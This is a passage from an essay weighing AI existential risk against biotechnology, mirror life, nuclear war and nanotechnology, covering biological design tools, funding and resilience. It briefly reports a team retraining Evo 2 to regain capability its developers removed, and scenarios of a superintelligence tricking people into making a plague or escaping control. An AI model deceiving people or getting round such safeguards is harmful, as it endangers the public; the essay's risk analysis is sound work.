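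AI tools for biology are hard to control once they exist. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so anyone can download and alter them. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Another team later trained the model on data from such viruses and recovered a modest ability at one of the tasks the developers had hoped to prevent.

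This supports giving narrow tools separate attention. Perfectly aligning a company's chatbot would not make a free protein model on a university's website any safer. Chan and colleagues add that techniques for aligning general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones, so AGI research would not solve the problem as a by-product.

But the two kinds of system are also merging, as Sandbrink had expected. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose models that use biological design tools to propose mutations. When the models could use the tools' feedback to revise their designs over several rounds, their pooled score for biosecurity risk rose from 0.359 to 0.475. The tools helped much less when they did not measure the property the models were trying to improve, and their limits seemed to cap the whole system's performance. The benchmark scores designs on a computer, so it does not show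 whether anyone could make them or whether they would work.

Regulating only narrow tools or only general models would therefore leave a gap, because the narrow tools set the limit on harm and the general models make them easier to use. One answer is to add a safeguard at a step that both routes to harm share. Sandbrink recommends requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen what their customers request. This screening needs to improve as AI produces designs that look unlike any known hazard, but it would also help against people who engineer pathogens without AI.

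### Harms that people already suffer

AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, starts from a different set of problems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the group, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but that AGI gets far too much of the attention. They make three objections to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions.

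One of the paper's objections is to technological determinism, the assumption that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. That assumption leaves only the question of how to align AGI, so citizens never get to ask whether they want it, who should build it and under what limits. Some company heads fit this description, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said his firm was confident it knew how to build AGI. The paper also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, but he fits poorly, because in the article it cites he demands that people shut AI development down.

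Another objection is to false precision. Surveys of AI researchers collect personal guesses about something that has never happened, yet people use the answers in calculations as if they were observed frequencies. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future generations then makes it outweigh any present injustice. Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. In a longer chain, human rights violations might weaken democracy, and weak democracies might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and much less studied, though they accept that the suspected bias needs empirical research.

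This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and enormous future populations. It weakens Nate Soares's argument much less, because if extinction is anywhere near as likely as he believes, people alive today have enough reason to act without counting future generations.

Their remaining objection is that extinction is a less neutral priority than it seems. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, but Loi and colleagues argue that the calculations favour whatever is easy to count, so dignity and justice lose out and political choices start to look like technical ones. The focus on extinction also suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding research on a distant danger that costs them nothing now, while avoiding responsibility for manipulation or discrimination by products they already sell. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million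 to AI safety research focused on alignment.

AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. It has tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. It also investigates algorithmic discrimination, the spread of data centres and the conditions of workers who help to train AI. This work can help people whether or not AGI is ever developed. It does not give funders a way to compare a case of discrimination with a small chance of extinction, and Loi and colleagues would say that no formula should be used to make that comparison.

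Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) put present harms first for a more practical reason. It argued that because AGI seemed remote and resources were limited, researchers and policymakers should spend most of their effort on urgent problems and come back to existential risk later. The premise that AGI is remote has become harder to defend. The article found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, but METR's finding about Anthropic, despite its caveats, suggests otherwise. The AlgorithmWatch paper holds up better because its main objections do not depend on AGI being far away.

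### Whether existential risk is a distraction

In 2023 *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms into steps and questions each of them. Critics say, for instance, that these warnings increase hype and investment. A simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT increased investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did add to the hype, critics would still have to show that the hype kept people from dealing with present harms.

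Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes of AI. In the last and largest experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was in the next ten years, and how large its impact would be.

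The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

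One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, where the estimate was 0.11 points higher.

The experiments are large and preregistered, and they are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But reading five headlines once is very different from seeing years of press coverage, and AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mainly about institutions. Even if people can worry about two risks at once, a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings weigh against a simple story about individuals, but leaves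 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To settle that, researchers would have to trace budgets and legislation and find out where the money would otherwise have gone.

### How smaller harms might accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that it is a mistake to separate AI's present harms from existential risks, as the debate over priorities does. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, made this separation when he said that the ethical concerns raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". Most writing on the subject describes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe. She adds accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society over years until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. *Current and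 Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, governments watch everyone, and AI has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

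Kasirzadeh borrows this reasoning from the study of complex systems such as power grids and financial markets. A failure in one part puts more load on others, which may fail in turn. Some failures also feed back and make the original problem worse. A system that has lost its reserves can then collapse after a shock it would once have absorbed. If this is right, centralised control of advanced AI will not be enough. She would add a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

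She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This helps explain how a collapse could become worldwide, but does little to explain why it would be permanent. The economies that the pandemic disrupted started working again. Bostrom would ask why humanity should fail to recover, and the story of 2040 ends before recovery could begin.

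The scenario also relies on more than today's AI. In it, new jobs never appear in large numbers because AI systems handle their own maintenance, improvement and even creative development, which sounds close to AGI. Kasirzadeh also does not claim that every social harm has existential consequences. Her argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about weak infrastructure and collapsing trust, but much less reason to care about an unfair hiring algorithm, which is better opposed on grounds of fairness.

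### The reply from those who put AGI first

People who put AGI first can agree that misuse of narrow AI might kill millions and still rank it lower. They can cite Soares's contrast between disasters and adversaries: unlike a virus or a cyberattack, a superintelligence might look for survivors. Although Brookings ranks present harms first, it too says the consequences of narrow systems going wrong may be dire but are "limited in scope".

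An AI model with a narrow scope could still contribute to widespread damage. A design tool may work only with proteins, but a contagious pathogen made with its help could spread as far as any other. Sandbrink's suggestion that designed pathogens might become an existential threat is speculative, and nobody has come close to demonstrating it. Still, only a fact about biology or human survival could rule it out, so the narrowness of the software is not a reason to dismiss it.

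The reply also matters only to people who rank dangers by their chance of ending humanity's prospects. Others may prefer to start with engineered pandemics because governments can act now by screening DNA orders. For those who do put existential catastrophe first, narrow AI's position depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is to leave no survivors, or too few to rebuild.

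## The case for putting biotechnology, nuclear weapons or nanotechnology first

Thousands of laboratories already alter viruses and bacteria, and nine states hold nuclear weapons, but nobody has built the kind of machine that once made people fear nanotechnology. The arguments for putting these technologies ahead of AI have little in common, though anyone making one has to answer Nate Soares's point that a war or a plague would probably leave survivors.

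### Biotechnology and the "unimportance" of superintelligence

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes the most direct argument for putting biology ahead of AGI. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates "central systems", which direct destruction, from "peripheral systems", which carry it out. A brain or a computer program can be a central system. Nuclear weapons, viruses and police forces are peripheral systems, and so are words, because they can prompt other people to act. A superintelligence that could neither communicate nor move anything would harm nobody, whereas an asteroid could end civilisation with no intelligence behind it. Stalin was able to have a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done it with the same brain in Switzerland.

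A new superintelligence would at first have only the peripheral systems that already exist, which people can use too. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos finds this scenario coherent but thinks malicious people could create such a plague sooner with narrow AI, which he calls "savant" software. He would therefore spend scarce resources on the most dangerous peripheral systems and on the narrow software that makes them easier to use.

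He ranks biotechnology above nuclear weapons because many more people could misuse it. By his count, only two people in the world can start a global nuclear war, and that number is stable. Biotechnology needs no heavy industry, and the public wants more of it because it cures diseases. He also expects attackers to stay ahead of defenders. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has a vaccine, and defenders have to prepare for every possible attack, since an attacker needs only one.

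### How many people, and how likely each is to act

Sotos uses a simple model to estimate how much a superintelligence would add to the danger from people. Suppose *N* people can end civilisation, they act independently, and each has the same probability *P* of doing it in any given year. The chance that none of them does it in a year is (1 − *P*)^*N*, and the chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). Civilisation's median lifespan is the value of *y* that makes this chance one half, which is about 0.69/(*NP*) when *P* is small.

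If 1,000 people each have a one in 100,000 chance of acting in a given year, the combined yearly risk is about 1%, so the median lifespan is 69 years. Doubling the number of people, or each person's chance of acting, reduces the median lifespan to about 35 years. Adding one more such person reduces it by only 25 days.

A superintelligence that was no more dangerous than one of these people would make equally little difference. Sotos also considers a far more dangerous one. He starts from a 2008 survey in which experts estimated a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people by 2100, but he assumes a 5% chance every year that it would end civilisation. That is about the same risk as 50,000 people would pose if each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The table applies his formula to three group sizes, using the same one-in-a-million chance per person.

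| People able to end civilisation | Median lifespan of civilisation | Loss from one more such person | Median lifespan with a superintelligence at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

The last row comes closest to supporting the paper's title. About 180,000 people published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and Sotos uses this as a rough count of people with the necessary knowledge. If they were all able to end civilisation, even a very hostile superintelligence would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by less than a year. In the first row, the same superintelligence shortens it by more than 200 years. Superintelligence is unimportant in this model only if a great many people can already end civilisation and each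 is likely enough to try.

The last row is hard to believe, because a median lifespan of 3.9 years would have given civilisation only about a one in seven chance of surviving from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. Either far fewer people have the ability than it assumes, or they are much less likely to use it. Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative. Because an attacker might need money as well as knowledge, he also counts the 2,755 people and families who had at least a billion dollars. If each had a one in a million annual chance of acting, civilisation's median lifespan would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15% annual chance, the median would drop to 4.2 years. A single determined actor can therefore add more risk than thousands of unlikely ones, and people who put AGI first think a superintelligence could be such an actor.

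### Whether superintelligence matters only if it comes first

Total risk cannot exceed 100%, so the more danger people create, the less a superintelligence can add. If biologists alone had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. Sotos concludes that superintelligence would bring great risk only if it came before the breakthroughs in biology that let many people make a civilisation-ending microbe. He suggests that progress in AI could even reduce the risk that superintelligence adds, because better biological software would increase the danger from people.

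The arithmetic behind the ceiling on total risk is right, but it supports funding biology first only if biology is already the larger danger. Suppose that biology has a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century and superintelligence, independently, has a 50% chance. The chance of surviving both is 45%. Eliminating the biological risk would raise it to 50%, while eliminating the AI risk would raise it to 90%. If the two risks were swapped, biology would be the better target.

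Sotos gives a reason to expect the biological danger first. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, including biology, so software that excels at biology has to exist before a superintelligence can. But the gap between the two could be short, because general-purpose models have improved at biology and many other subjects at the same time.

Sotos also counts more disasters as existential than Bostrom does. He defines civilisation as having collapsed if it loses so much technology that it can no longer, for example, communicate across interstellar space. A pandemic that set humanity back to 1850 would meet that definition, but Bostrom would not count it as existential if people later regained what they had lost.

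Sotos's practical advice to guard laboratories and weapons is more convincing than the claim in his title. Some people think this would be useless against a superintelligence because it would foresee every defence. Sotos replies that even a brilliant plan may need things that take time to make, such as billions of doses of a virus, and that people could use this time to interfere. These defences would also protect against human attackers if no superintelligence ever appeared. They would do less against a machine that invented new weapons or gained control through persuasion and politics.

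### Mirror life

Sotos worries about people who want to cause a disaster. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that well-meaning researchers might cause one by creating bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024).

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and the reversal would have to happen all at once. Scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror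 DNA, and other researchers are learning to assemble simple cells from non-living parts.

The danger is that other organisms might not recognise mirror bacteria. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. It might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would be worse at using some foods, but nature contains enough nutrients without handedness for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow.

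Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubt that safeguards would be enough. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might undo this, and someone could deliberately remove the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across the whole biosphere.

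Soares's argument is weaker against a microbe that lives permanently in soil and water and also kills crops than against an ordinary plague. The islands and food stores that he expected to save some people would help much less, and the survivors could die without anything hunting them down.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, though, so the warning extrapolates from experiments on molecules and from general biology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that some of its claims, such as whether the bacteria would outcompete natural ones, could be confirmed only by making the bacteria. The warning carries some extra weight because most of the group began as sceptics about the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

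In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away and would take large investments. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, cites expert estimates of "within the next few decades". In related work, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026 a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that copied its own genome and divided for a few generations, though it is neither mirror-image nor fully alive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the path to a mirror bacterium, according to The Straits Times.

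Institutions have responded fairly quickly to mirror life, a danger that is still hypothetical. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low, in a brief that the United Nations University quotes. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in the "dangerous gain-of-function research" it will no longer fund (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026).

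These steps leave large gaps. No binding global ban exists, and the American policy covers only federally funded work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in research rules, notes that stopping all privately funded work would take further legislation. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that experts feared its wider limits on gain-of-function research could harm public health by ending carefully regulated work.

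Scientists also disagree about how early research toward mirror bacteria should stop. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, which makes them useful as medicines, and Adamala and colleagues do not want new restrictions on most of this work. They would draw the line at complete sets of mirror genes or proteins from which somebody could build a cell. Others would draw it elsewhere, because the techniques that yield useful drugs also bring mirror bacteria closer.

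Kalra and colleagues argue that governments cannot wait for evidence of harm, because the first successful experiment may also make containment impossible. Yudkowsky says much the same about the first superintelligence. But the incentives differ greatly. Companies expect enormous profits from AGI, while mirror bacteria offer few benefits that researchers cannot get in other ways. Kalra and colleagues still think some people might go ahead, either because they reject the warning or because they imagine they could control mirror life as a weapon. They want the United States to promise never to create it and to work openly with China, since secrecy could start a competition to develop it.

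Mirror life is a strong reason to keep some people working on biology whatever happens in AI. It is a weaker reason to rank biology as a whole above AI, because the danger is probably years away and there is a fairly clear way to avoid it.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear war could begin this year, with weapons that already exist and plans that governments already have. People can still prevent the risks from mirror life or a misaligned AGI by deciding not to create them, whereas nuclear arsenals have to be controlled or dismantled. Even after dismantling, the knowledge of how to rebuild them would remain.

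Nuclear war is also a state risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were, for illustration, 1%, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 63%. Halving the yearly chance would reduce this to 39%, but only if the improvement lasted the whole century. Arms-control treaties and reliable warning systems start reducing the risk immediately and need constant upkeep. Work on aligning a superintelligence, by contrast, might achieve nothing for years and then matter enormously in a short period.

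Nuclear specialists, unlike AI researchers, can draw on decades of experience with crises and with measures that seem to have helped. Sotos credits enormous effort over 75 years with limiting both the number of people who can launch a nuclear attack and the chance that they will. Supporters of nuclear work can point out that this effort has to continue, though those who would put new money elsewhere can answer that governments already pay for much of it.

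The main route from nuclear war to extinction is the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. The cooling could last for years if enough soot rose above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known recent estimate of the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and worked out how crops, fisheries and livestock would respond. They estimated that, mostly from starvation, more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, so better cooperation could reduce the toll, as could emergency foods.

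Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war with 100 bombs, and found that most of the soot would stay too low. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel in the burning area. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, and the answer would depend on which cities burned and in what weather.

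In the model, even the worst of the six wars left more than a billion people alive, with countries such as Australia and New Zealand in a better position than most. The study did not estimate the chance of extinction, but its results do not suggest that extinction is likely, which fits what specialists told Carl Shulman in 2012. The case for putting nuclear weapons first is therefore stronger for people who care mostly about those now alive than for people who follow Bostrom.

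### How an AI race could lead to war

Work on AI and work on nuclear weapons may overlap, because competition over AI could lead to nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing for superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI, and they describe several ways the race could lead to war.

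Faster military AI would give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that felt it was falling behind might let machines take part in launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Several nations have promised to keep humans in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would. An enemy might manipulate the AI, or it might miss something a person would grasp intuitively.

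AI would also make it harder to know which side was stronger. States can count each other's missiles using spies and satellites, but they can't measure an AI's abilities in the same way, and a cyberattack might have crippled one side's forces without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

Finally, a government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to develop superintelligence. A superintelligence might be able to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that no missile could get through, which would leave the other side without a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. But the fear of losing their deterrent could still make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large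 share of the world's advanced chips and is already at the centre of tension between China and the United States.

The paper gives reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. Visible signs of an AI rapidly improving itself might change their minds. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, although American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

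These arguments do not make nuclear weapons a higher priority than AI. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than war, and most of their remedies concern AI safety. But if they are right, the yearly chance of nuclear war is not fixed, and people who work on crisis communication or launch procedures are also making the arrival of advanced AI less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also want governments to share solutions to alignment, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

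### The rise and decline of nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would put reactive molecules exactly where they were wanted, instead of mixing substances and letting them react, as chemists usually do. He argued that living cells already show the principle, since their molecular machines build proteins by following instructions in genes.

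One assembler would take far too long to make anything large, so Drexler suggested that assemblers could first copy themselves. In his example, each copy takes 1,000 seconds, so the number of assemblers doubles 36 times in ten hours and one assembler becomes about 69 billion (2^36). The machines would weigh a tonne in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they did not run out of raw material first. In the nightmare version, which people called "grey goo", the machines escape and turn living things into more machines.

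Around 2010, rationalists argued about whether self-replicating nanotechnology was a greater danger than AGI, and one of them compared the two on three points. Nanotechnology seemed easier to build and therefore more urgent, since the Singularity Institute reportedly expected self-replicating machines before AGI. AGI looked worse on the number of possible mistakes, because almost any mistake in a powerful AI's design might be fatal, whereas the danger of runaway copying in nanotechnology lay mainly in the copying mechanism. The danger of AGI was also easier to miss, because an engineer building a self-copying machine would almost certainly notice the problem, but an enthusiastic AI researcher might easily not.

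The comparison works best for accidents. Somebody who wanted a self-copying weapon would see the hazard and build it anyway. The comparison also leaves out mass-produced weapons, which Shulman considered the main danger, and assumes that engineers could build Drexler's machines.

Many chemists thought molecular assemblers could not work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom involved in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too thick to fit into the space, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and other molecular machines in cells control reactions without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials, so they are poor evidence for machines that could build almost anything.

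The rationalists continued the argument in simpler terms. One critic compared a molecular factory to a production line buried in sticky gravel. A defender objected that the comparison was unfair because Drexler meant his factories to operate in a vacuum. The critic replied that no such factory existed and nobody knew how to make one. Neither side could take the argument much further. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that people can build artificial ones that work faster, handle more materials and operate outside the conditions life needs.

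Drexler came to think that grey goo was the wrong thing to worry about. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing could be done in a factory fixed in one place, without free-roaming machines that copy themselves. The factory could make products, including parts for another factory, but could not survive in the wild. Runaway machines would be hard to make and would serve no manufacturing purpose, so they thought an accident was unlikely. They considered deliberate misuse, especially for new weapons, the more serious danger. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

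Nanotechnology slowly fell in the movement's rankings because nobody had built a prototype. Researchers kept using the word, but mostly for small particles, coatings and electronic parts that do not replicate themselves. Meanwhile, AI made visible progress, and biologists learned to design proteins and synthesise genomes. Some of the dangers people had feared from artificial molecular machines now seemed more likely to come from modified organisms. Writers on superintelligence kept nanotechnology in their scenarios mainly as something an AI might invent.

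Drexler, too, has turned to AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite his recent essays on how advanced AI could make it easier for rivals to cooperate. An assembler may still be possible even though no one has built one in forty years, and a sufficiently capable AI might solve problems that human chemists could not. But anyone who expects AI to make nanotechnology possible has a reason to work on AI first.

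## The case for spreading effort across many risks

A foundation with a hundred million pounds could split the money between alignment research, vaccine development and talks between nuclear powers, and some people in the movement think it should. Some of them doubt that anyone can rank the risks, while others expect the good projects in any one field to run out. Still others would rather make society more resilient to disasters in general, or object to a few experts choosing for everybody.

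### Estimates that may not support a ranking

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving its chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

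and the expert has supplied only P(X | A). Suppose a calculation puts some risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The full probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

Such doubts tend to narrow the gap between risks. An estimate of one in 100,000 for extinction through nuclear war could easily be a hundred times too low, while one of 10% for AI can't be more than ten times too low. But these doubts don't necessarily change the order of the risks. Toby Ord, the paper's lead author, later gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century, which made it one of the largest risks on his list.

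Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise such rankings much more harshly in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in existential-risk studies, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at its counterpart in Cambridge. They think the field favours speculative dangers over well-documented ones. Extensive data on climate change limits the scenarios researchers can propose for how it might end humanity, but there is little data to rule out scenarios about superintelligence because nobody has built one. Ord himself calls the case for AI risk the most speculative case for any major risk in his book.

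Cremer and Kemp also distrust expected value, which is calculated by multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that the offer's expected value still exceeds the wallet's. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers should ignore dangers below some threshold of plausibility. Colleagues told them that AGI is likely enough to matter without an argument based on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. They reply that this leaves the general problem unsolved and relies on doubtful estimates, but anyone who accepts those estimates has a reasonable answer in the case of AI.

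Uncertainty by itself is not a reason to split money equally. Someone who thinks AI is probably the larger risk should still expect to do more good by funding work on AI, if money is equally effective in each field. Uncertainty is a better reason to fund more research before choosing, as the LessWrong critic wanted in 2010, and to keep some capacity in every field. A funder that let all its biosecurity groups close could not quickly rebuild them if the ranking of risks changed.

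### When splitting a budget helps

Even a funder who is certain which risk is largest may do better by splitting the money. Suppose they have £20 million and can spend each half on either AI or pandemics. The table shows four invented cases. The figures show how much the money reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe, in chances per million.

| How returns behave | First £10m on AI | Second £10m on AI | First £10m on pandemics | Total if all goes to AI | Total if split equally |
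|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Diminish slowly | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Diminish steeply | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing works below £20m | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Splitting £20 million equally between AI and pandemics is better than spending it all on AI only if the second £10 million on AI would achieve less than the first £10 million on pandemics. This happens when there are a few excellent AI projects and the rest are mediocre. If returns diminish slowly, spending it all on AI is still better. A small budget spread widely may also achieve nothing if each project needs a minimum amount of money to work, as when a laboratory needs enough specialists or a campaign has to win a vote.

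Diminishing returns can also justify a very unequal portfolio. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and pandemics 2%, and each £10 million removes a tenth of the remaining risk in its field. The first £10 million would remove one percentage point of risk if spent on AI, but only 0.2 if spent on pandemics. Pandemics should get nothing until about £150 million has gone to AI and brought its risk down to roughly 2%. After that, further money should be split about equally between the two.

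The return on a donation depends on how much everyone has already spent in that field, so a donor with £1 million can usually give it all to the best field without using up the opportunities there, even if the movement as a whole should diversify. Large funders already diversify to some extent. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI risks by December 2021 (some of it unrelated to existential risk), $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to global catastrophic risks more generally, so AI received about three-fifths of the total across these three areas.

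### Measures that help against several dangers

Some spending reduces several risks at once. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond, even if it could not cause one directly. A society with fragile power grids and little stored food is more vulnerable to cyberattacks, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war. Emergency food production would help after any disaster that ruined harvests.

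Cremer and Kemp think researchers in the field neglect such measures because they study one hazard at a time. Climate scientists divide risk into the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the dangers created by the response. Cremer and Kemp give the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might look fairly safe on its own, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had been hiding would return very quickly. A researcher who only asked whether each hazard could kill everyone would miss this combination.

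Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, apply the same reasoning to institutions. The outcome of many crises depends on how well governments and scientific communities work together, so better group decisions should help with most of them. This is plausible, but budgeting for better group decisions is much harder than budgeting for a vaccine factory.

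### Ignored warnings about pandemics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for their scepticism about superintelligence, made the case for general resilience in autumn 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their essay, on whether AI safety should be a big-tent or a small-tent movement, followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people who give such warnings are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings harm the cause of safety. But they agree with effective altruists that society invests far too little in protection against catastrophes, and their main evidence is what happened to advice on pandemics.

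In September 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*. The board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the board put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries.

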